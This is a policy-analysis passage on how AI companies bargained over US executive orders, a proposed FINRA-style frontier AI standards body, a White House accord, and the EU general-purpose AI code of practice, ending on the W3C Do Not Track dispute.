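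*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) also identifies the shorter window as a change. It is the only change of much practical importance. The companies had asked for a window 76 days shorter than the draft's, and they got one 60 days shorter.

The companies may have gained less than the two figures suggest, because both are maximums. A company that offered the government a week's access, or none, would have complied with either text. SiliconANGLE described the draft as asking for "at least 90 days", but the version that Gizmodo published says "up to". Even so, officials tend to ask for the maximum that an official document allows, and a lab that expects to hand over its model one month early is better off than one that expects to do so three months early.

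The timing is consistent with a concession. Companies asked for a shorter window, but it was still 90 days in the draft Trump refused to sign, and it was shortened afterwards. But if SiliconANGLE is right about when companies received the draft, they had it for less than two days before the planned ceremony, so officials may simply not have had time to change it.

The complaint that reportedly mattered most was Sacks's warning that the scheme might become compulsory. The order also did nothing further to address this, as the clause ruling out mandatory licensing is identical in both versions. The Treasury kept its leading role, which had surprised some observers because CISA and NIST usually handle safety reviews.

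On the other side, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to sign the draft and called for more government oversight of frontier models. Officials who wanted some kind of order had good reason to shorten the window themselves so that Trump would accept the order. If they did, the companies had no veto and benefited because the president had one.

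Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after industry contact. The May draft was already voluntary, so this pattern does not describe the change from May to June, and any retreat from binding review came earlier. Lennett recalls that before the May draft some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines.

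A voluntary scheme also gives each developer a de facto veto over the testing of its own models, since the government cannot examine a model that a company declines to submit. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy, and a company that has not seen the rules cannot easily ask for better ones.

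### A regulator on the Wall Street model

On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more ambitious plan, a new American standards body that would test frontier models before their release. According to the Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, the industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models. It would then test all such models, whatever their origin and whether or not they were open-source, for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt.

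At first, labs would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year and that the leaders of the other major labs broadly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Block and Box endorsed the idea within days, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stricter regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration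 because it would be a government agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release.

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms and licenses people who work in them. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets.

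Brokers pay for FINRA but do not control it. Its by-laws require the board to have more public governors than industry ones, and member firms elect only some of the industry governors. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which must approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself. A firm that deals in securities with the American public generally has to belong to FINRA.

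A large brokerage can lobby against a FINRA rule, but it has very little to trade for concessions. It cannot block the rule by voting against it, and it cannot credibly threaten to leave, because leaving would mean giving up most of its business. In the five-lab example, it would be a lab E whose refusal neither stops the others nor lets it free-ride.

Hassabis's body would have reached that position only in its compulsory stage. A lab could refuse during the voluntary stage and lose little, but refusing later would shut it out of the American market. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, access to that market was the only reason he gave for a foreign company to submit. A firm that dislikes the eventual rule therefore has its best chance to resist at the beginning, when it has to do almost nothing under the scheme. That may be why people objected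 so strongly to purely voluntary arrangements in May and again in August.

### Lobbying, and a demand for consensus

The White House took up the idea quickly. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a plan, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the administration had circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory body for companies with the most advanced models, but Trump did not issue it.

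Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call with Trump in the week of 17 August, according to a Politico report that Constantin relays. The White House was then considering two designs, one like FINRA and the other a voluntary scheme like the American film industry's ratings. According to a later Wall Street Journal report, summarised by NDTV Profit, Musk and Huang had also raised objections in separate conversations with Trump. Their main worry, according to the Journal's sources, was that the body would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The administration then stopped developing the plan. Officials told AI executives that it was hard to agree on regulation because chief executives kept contacting the president to object.

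Stan (2026), also drawing on The Information's reporting, writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. This is compatible with the lobbying explanation, since lobbying can reduce support for a draft, but some officials may have disliked it without being lobbied.

White House officials then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they should reach a consensus on standards within the industry before the government involved itself further. This account comes from 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report.

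If "the industry" means all the leading companies, this condition gives each of them a de facto veto. Meta could keep the government out just by continuing to disagree, without winning a majority or convincing anyone else, because an agreement that excluded Meta would hardly count as an industry consensus. The same is true of Nvidia and Musk's company.

A company that prefers having no regulator to having any regulator also loses nothing by using its veto, whereas lab E in the five-lab example loses the small gain from the rule when talks fail. The company can therefore refuse indefinitely, which makes its threat credible. But its preference leaves little room for a deal, since the other labs may have nothing to offer that it wants more than the status quo.

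Meta's power lasts only as long as the White House insists on consensus, whereas the other members of a consortium can remove a member's formal veto only by the procedure they have agreed on. Officials could drop the consensus condition or decide that five of the six companies are enough. They could also say they only ever meant the three firms they were talking to, which is a possible reading of 李's summary. The condition also applies only to the government's part in the project. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic needed nobody's consent to set up their own body.

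Access to the president matters more in this arrangement than a company's size or the quality of its objection. Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage at a conference on 14 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A small lab with the same complaint would have had to publish it instead of raising it with the president.

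Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a small lab, accepted that AI needs guardrails but accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez competes with these labs, but they also drew criticism from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who does not. Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), and warned that people could see it as "moat digging".

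The worry is reasonable because whoever defines a frontier model decides which companies must take the tests, and a company that writes the tests will probably write ones its own models can pass. A rich lab can handle months of paperwork that might put a new rival out of business. Companies that publish their models' weights also have reason to worry because they cannot withdraw a model if a test later reveals a fault.

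Some objections to the proposed body could have been met by changing its design. Hassabis had already proposed seats for open-source representatives and an exemption for less capable models. A company whose only concern was that three rivals would run the body could have asked for more seats, or for a government majority on the board, and then supported it. There is no report that Zuckerberg, Musk or Huang did so. Their public remarks suggest a broader objection. Huang said the industry needed no new laws or regulations, and Zuckerberg thought each lab could pace itself.

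Musk's position is less clear. He reportedly opposed the body in private but publicly endorsed Amodei's call to pace AI development. According to Fladgate, he also suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release. That would provide outside testing without a central regulator, but it would also let each lab inspect its rivals' unreleased products.

### The three labs go ahead without the objectors

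OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They have provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The body would mostly write standards for others to apply. According to 李, it would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. This would go further than the Frontier Model Forum's issue briefs, although Stan notes that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers.

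The founders had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models. Members of the working group thought the center might lack the resources to do all the testing that frontier models now require, and some wanted to add tests to its existing ones. The division of work between the two bodies and the terms of membership were also unsettled.

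The companies also had not decided who would run the standards body. People under discussion for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who had been Joe Biden's science adviser; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The group was considering Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, for scientific adviser. It had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

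The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A few websites have since described a formal launch, but they are not reliable enough to confirm it.

The plan copies FINRA's industry funding and some of its functions but leaves out the parts that keep brokers from bargaining over the rules. No government agency would approve the Authority's standards, as the SEC does FINRA's, no law would require a lab to join, and a lab that left could still sell its models. The founders could appoint a board with a majority of outsiders, as FINRA has, and the names on their list suggest some interest in independent leadership. But without government backing, even an independent board would have to worry about a founder leaving. If Google left, the two remaining companies would have standards that a large rival did not follow.

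The founders have therefore removed the objectors' veto, but they now have a similar problem among themselves. Because there are only three founders, each is close to indispensable, and the bargaining could resemble the case where one refusal stops everything. A minimum participation clause would help little in such a small group.

Meta need not join. The working group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though the Authority's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. This looks like the exemption that a holdout might demand, but there is no report that Meta asked for it. The group may have thought that Meta's models fell short of the frontier, or preferred to avoid a fight. Meta can free-ride on any public confidence in AI that the Authority creates, but it has no part in writing the threshold that may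 later bring its models in, which is roughly what it had complained about.

### All six sign a promise to check themselves

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, both camps signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Trump, who had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI. Nadella and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

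The accord's text takes up about a page. Infosecurity Magazine lists four layers of control that companies with frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
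3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

A company that did all of this conscientiously would be safer than one that did none of it. But each company designs its own controls and chooses who audits them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. An auditor can report that a lab's controls work as intended even if the lab designed them to do very little.

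The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July | Standards Authority, as planned in September | White House accord, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Any lab with a frontier model | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; other members undecided | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia |
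| Testing before release | By the body itself | Common standards for outside testers; its own role undecided | Each company's own controls, with an outside auditor |
| Government's role | Federal oversight | None | Brokered the accord; no power to enforce it |
| If a company fails or refuses | Eventually, no deployment in the US | Not set out | No penalty |

The accord covers more companies than the Authority and requires less of each. The three supporters of a regulator gave up nothing by signing, since they could keep planning their own body. The three objectors accepted outside auditors, which is more than Huang's remarks suggested they would accept, but each company largely controls the terms.

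Two months later, on 3 December, officials met the six companies and announced a timetable, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review whether they are complying.

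The promise about the board committee is the weakest of these, because a company that misses the date can say it only aimed to meet it. The December deadline for having an auditor is firmer and easier to check. However, four weeks is a short time to choose one, and a company in a hurry may prefer an auditor that already knows the company. None of the dates carries a penalty. No earlier timetable has surfaced, so it is impossible to tell whether a company bargained for these dates or the White House picked them.

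Binding rules could still follow. In October Trump created an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due at about the beginning of February, just after the companies' last deadline. If the companies expect it to recommend binding rules, they have a reason to meet their deadlines, but they may not expect that, because Trump has repeatedly spoken against regulation.

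The accord's most important clause may be one that has had little attention, in which the signatories agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Meta, xAI and Nvidia have no vote in the Authority, but they will presumably attend these meetings. If the six signatories decide by consensus, each will have a formal veto over any common standard. The objectors could then use the meetings to block standards that the three labs are writing in the Authority, or ask for concessions in return for approving them.

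Later that autumn, many of the same companies took part in an even looser effort, the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles celebrated at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The principles are ten broad statements about AI serving people. ABP Live's *Britain's King Charles celebrates new set of 'Humane Principles for AI'* reports that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. They impose no requirement that a company would need an exemption from.

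### Blocked, or bought off?

The four questions get different answers for the June order, the federal standards body and the accord.

Some companies asked for a shorter testing window in the order and got most of what they asked for. Each could have refused to take part in a voluntary scheme, so they had some power over it. But those who reportedly stopped the signing may not be the companies that wanted 14 days, in which case the companies gained from somebody else's intervention. Trump had also said he disliked parts of the order, and he might have shortened the window without hearing from any of them.

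The objectors to the standards body had a very effective means of blocking it, which they reportedly used. They asked that the body not exist. If they did block it, they used a veto but did not win a concession in exchange for consent, because they never consented. The claim that they blocked it relies on anonymous officials and assumes that the plan would otherwise have found enough support inside an administration that was wary of regulation.

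The accord looks most like a trade of consent for a concession, though no one has reported that the executives demanded this text or refused a stronger one. Three executives who had reportedly fought a regulator signed a joint text that contained no regulator, and a weaker text for everyone is a common concession. But Trump had his own reasons to prefer it. He had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and wanted companies to police themselves, so he might have offered the same text even if all six companies had asked for a regulator.

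The August draft order would help settle the matter. The Information's account of it relies on two people who had seen it, so nobody can yet compare it with the accord line by line, as one can with the May and June orders. If the draft contained similar controls and an outside body to enforce them, somebody removed that body before 29 September, and it would be worth knowing who asked for the removal.

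## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union published the drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, so anyone can see which requirements changed and when. That is not yet possible for the White House's August draft order. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. No company had a vote on it, but the largest developers could make it look like a failure by refusing to sign. Google and Microsoft asked for one safety requirement to become optional. The next draft made it optional, and the final text kept part of that change. Meta refused to sign, but this won it no exemption because the Act applies to it anyway. Refusing also seems to have done Meta little harm so far.

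### Who wrote the code, and why signatures mattered

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed thirteen independent experts in September 2024 to draft the code. They led four working groups, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere could comment. The experts produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and a final version on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies could choose whether to sign it.

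A company that disliked a draft could therefore argue against it but not stop it. The company's signature was valuable because there were so few to collect. The code's longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide make them.

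A civil-society participant quoted anonymously in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* said the code would be "a joke" if the model developers didn't sign, so the drafters wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". This is an outsider's guess at the drafters' motives, but Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati make a similar criticism in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). They argue that some people in the EU had come to measure the code's success by the number of Big Tech signatures, which let companies dilute it by threatening not to sign.

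They also thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using. It could adopt the code without any signatures and make it the official basis for judging compliance with the Act. That was a much better fallback than an unsigned document, although using it would have meant a more open conflict with American companies and the Trump administration.

### Three safety requirements from draft to draft

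The clearest match between a company's request and a change in the text concerns discrimination. The December 2024 draft included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" in a list of systemic risks that companies would have to look for and reduce. A second list of risks was optional. In lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move discrimination to the optional list.

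Under the experts' March draft, a company now had to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament told Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that they were very worried about the new treatment of such risks.

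The final text partly reversed the change. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Discrimination is not one of the four named risks. But a signatory must also list other possible systemic risks, drawing on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, and then decide which of them its own model poses. It must define measurable capability levels at which the danger increases for each of the four named risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if such levels don't suit them. Google and Microsoft thus kept discrimination off the compulsory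 list, but they now have to consider whether their models pose that risk.

There was a respectable legal argument for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced capabilities, and even a fairly primitive model can discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights.

The second requirement, key performance indicators for checking whether a company has kept a commitment, disappeared altogether. In the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, the chairs said they were still deliberating over the indicators. The March draft dropped them and gave developers more freedom in how they met the code's safety aims, according to LexisNexis. The July version did not restore them. Without them, a regulator will find it harder to show that a company has fallen short, though indicators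 written in 2024 might also have dated quickly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had complained that the code went beyond the Act and would hold back innovation, but that complaint is so general that it could explain almost any cut.

The third requirement was evaluation by outsiders. Under the March draft, developers of systemic-risk models had to have independent experts evaluate the models, as the industry association techUK (2025) noted. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had pushed back on external evaluation. The final text still requires it, with two exceptions.

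A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe. To qualify, it must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, find that the model scores no more than trivially higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of nothing else about the model that would materially raise the risk. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception looks easier to abuse, because the developer runs the search itself. The developer must justify using either exception in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

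After releasing a model, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. They normally cannot delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. These are considerable demands, given that firms could have declined to sign.

The same non-profit representative said that the resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The March draft weakened several copyright requirements. For instance, it replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on datasets bought or borrowed from others with a duty to make reasonable efforts to get information about them. Companies seem to have won most where they pushed hardest, as one would expect if the drafters were worried about losing signatures. But copyright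 law on AI training was also unsettled, which gave the drafters a separate reason for caution.

### The complaint about privileged access

In an investigation published in April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers could attend special workshops with the chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations could attend only larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted for other people's questions and reacted with emojis. Civil society got its own workshop only after the March draft, and organisers told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

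Google thought the imbalance favored the other participants. It had complained to the Commission in January that they heavily outnumbered the developers. They did, but a company gains more from an hour with the drafters than from being in the majority on a video call.

Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the chairs' introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which lists "provider workshops" as a way of giving feedback separate from the working groups. The Commission could have defended the workshops by arguing that developers know their own models best. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank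 Pour Demain considered the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

In June the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that one of them, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award during the drafting. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. A consultant could have influenced what the drafters read, but there is no evidence that any did.

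The dispute matters because the companies' access to the chairs, rather than their veto, could explain their gains. A firm that can raise its objection with the chairs in private may persuade them without making a threat.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the entire code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

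Meta had called the December draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist said that it would not sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati instead describe Meta's position in February 2025, months before the final text, as a flat refusal. The difference affects how to interpret the following months, because only a conditional refusal invites bargaining. By July the drafters had dropped the performance indicators and softened the copyright rules, but Meta still refused, either because the changes were too small or because it had never intended to sign.

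Meta announced its refusal to sign on 18 July. It said that the code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Nemitz and Oueslati suspect a further motive, since American companies could also refuse in order to show support for their government's campaign against European digital rules.

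The code went ahead without Meta, so Meta had no de facto veto. Google alone probably had none either. But if Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stayed out, the safety chapter would have had few of the companies it was written for. Because the power to block lay with a group, the identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers matters more. Corporate Europe Observatory takes it as proof of coordination. The two companies may instead have copied the same trade association's paper, but either way the drafters faced the same demand from both.

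Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter but declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Because companies can sign the chapters separately, a dispute over copyright need not stop a company from accepting the safety rules. Separate signing also lets every company accept only the chapters it likes, though the Act's obligations on the other subjects still apply.

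| | Google and other full signatories | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must comply with the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows compliance on safety | Through the code | Through the code | By other means |
| Shows compliance on transparency and copyright | Through the code | By other means | By other means |

### What the AI Act does to a threat to refuse

The Act is a legal backstop, a law that applies if a voluntary arrangement fails or a firm stays out. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. A non-signatory has to devise its own methods and show that they satisfy the Act, which Nemitz and Oueslati expect to take extensive work. It may also face closer scrutiny, as the law firm Wilson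 Sonsini warned its clients in *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories can still be found in breach of the Act, because the code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Lab E in the five-lab example could refuse and pay nothing, but a developer that refuses the code still has to pay for compliance, and may pay more. Suppose following the code would cost a company 10 and proving compliance some other way would cost 13. The company should sign without any concession, and its threat to refuse isn't credible. But if it expects officials to check so rarely that the alternative would cost only 7, it will refuse unless the drafters reduce the cost of the code to 7. The backstop therefore limits what a company can extract only to the extent that the company expects the Commission to enforce the law.

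In spring 2025 companies had some reason to expect little enforcement. The Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. In Paris that February, US Vice President JD Vance had warned that European regulation could "kill" AI, and Donald Trump had threatened tariffs on governments that fined American technology companies. The Act also called for a code by 2 May, a deadline the Commission missed, and the duties began three months after that date. A company willing to do without the code could therefore wait longer than the Commission could.

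### What refusal has cost Meta

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a developer to correct a fault and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act caps fines for general-purpose models at 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

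Later that month the Commission sent requests for information about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It was reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not imply wrongdoing. Meta may have received one, as may companies that signed the code.

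In October the Commission also had draft rules on how it would pursue fines. It normally has five years to impose a fine, but under the draft any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The draft would expose Google and Meta equally to a late fine.

Meta also faces two EU cases that do not rest on the AI Act. On 3 December the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (Xinhua, *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026). In a separate competition case, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Signing the code would probably not have prevented either case. Google signed, and the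 Commission still decided to fine it €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

Four months into enforcement, there is no public sign of an AI Act penalty against Meta. Its lawyers and engineers have presumably had extra work, but nobody outside the company knows how much. Some of the compliance work can wait, because models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By not signing, Meta also gave up a place on the taskforce where signatories discuss with the AI Office how to apply the code.

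Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". If that period passes without action against any non-signatory, companies will have less to fear from refusing to sign the next version of the code.

There is no sign yet of a new version of the safety chapter. The Commission has since issued a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations had signed by August 2026. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into the general-purpose AI code after a member of the European Parliament objected that it excuses some developers from keeping energy-use records that the Act requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. If the objection is right, the experts had no power to grant this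 exemption, and signatories could not safely rely on it.

### Which changes count as concessions?

The demotion of discrimination is the best candidate for a concession won through veto power. Google and Microsoft asked for this specific change, and they could have seriously damaged the code if they and a few other firms had refused to sign. Google had also cast doubt on whether it would sign. The two firms got the change in March and kept part of it in July.

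It is much less certain whether they would have got the change anyway. The Commission was already cutting regulation in the name of competitiveness. A week after Meta and Google criticised the code in February, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". She may have been responding to them or simply stating her policy. American pressure could also have contributed, although one well-known example, a letter from the US mission to the EU, came in late April, after the March draft.

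Groups that had no valuable signature to withhold had mixed success in changing the code. Reporters Without Borders wanted it to protect the right to reliable information and walked out when it was dissatisfied, but the drafters continued without it. The July version did restore some protection for fundamental rights after campaigners and parliamentarians protested. The companies were not the only ones who could change the text, and their success in March may owe as much to argument and access as to any fear that they would refuse to sign.

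The external evaluation requirement is evidence that firms' ability to refuse to sign did not have a large effect on the code. Companies resisted the requirement, but Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a code that included it. Because the AI Act backed the code, the drafters could evidently insist on an expensive requirement and still get most of the signatures they wanted.

Meta asked for significant changes to the code and some followed, but it did not trade its consent for them, because it never signed. It won no exemption from the Act and lost the easier route to compliance. It may still benefit from the concessions other firms obtained. If officials use the code as a benchmark when they judge a non-signatory's own methods, a weaker code lowers the standard Meta has to match. That advantage would last only as long as the Commission leaves the code unchanged.

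## Do Not Track and delay in internet standards

Meta still had to obey the AI Act after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, but no comparable law backed Do Not Track, a signal that a web browser sends to ask sites not to track its user. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, opened a working group in 2011 to define the signal. The advertising industry wanted a narrow meaning. The group's chairs rejected the industry's text in 2013, and its main alliance left the group. Too few websites then adopted the group's version, and W3C closed the group in 2019. The advertisers changed little in the text, but they never had to follow it. A business that profits from the status quo can gain more from that than from a concession.

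### How the group made decisions

The group worked on two documents. One set out how a browser sends the signal, a short code ("DNT:1") attached to each page request, and how a site replies. The other, which caused most of the trouble, set out what a site must do for users who send the signal.

Under the group's W3C charter, the chair was to seek consensus first. If members still disagreed after a proper discussion, the chair was to record a decision and any objections, possibly after a formal vote, and move on. Under W3C's general rules, which Roy Fielding quoted in a mailing-list message, a group should favour the proposal with the weakest objections, even if a large majority supports another proposal to which a few people strongly object.

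A company therefore gained little by bringing in allies to outvote the others, and it could not stop a decision merely by withholding its agreement. It needed an objection the chairs considered strong. It could also register a formal objection, which W3C's director had to consider before letting a document advance. The objection might delay the document or even overturn a decision, but it was not a formal veto because the director made the final decision.

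The industry's real power lay outside the procedure, because W3C cannot make a website follow a standard. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), the final version of the second document, describes practices that a site may claim to follow. A site that made no such claim could ignore the signal. If most advertising companies ignored it, switching it on would do nothing for users, so together the companies had a de facto veto.

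### Two meanings of "track"

W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) contains the chairs' own history of the dispute. Privacy groups and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted the signal to limit companies' data collection. The industry took it mainly to mean that companies should stop targeting advertisements at the user. Suppose someone with the signal switched on visits a page about diabetes. Under the industry's interpretation, that person should not later see diabetes advertisements on other sites, but an advertising company could still keep a record of the visit. Under the other interpretation, the company should not have that record, except for a few permitted purposes.

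In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of American advertising associations, promised at a White House event to start work on recognising browser signals, and expected to finish within nine months. But it said it would treat the signals as a way for consumers to express a choice under its own principles, which left open whether the signals would limit data collection.

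A year later, at a meeting near Boston, the group discussed two possible compromises. The first came from a proposal by Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association. Under it, companies would stop keeping a detailed history of each user's browsing. For example, they might record that someone had visited a newspaper's site but not which article they read.

This failed because the advertisers wanted to keep the full addresses for other purposes. Some said they might need them for years to detect fraud and security threats. Another representative of the bureau said that accounting law required companies to keep detailed records for up to seven years. Companies also needed proof that they had delivered the advertisements a client had paid for, and the industry's measurement auditor normally expected them to keep it for a year. But the auditor's president told the group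 that it had waived this requirement when companies asked for privacy reasons, so at least one of the stated needs was more flexible than it had sounded. Privacy advocates concluded that companies would delete very little.

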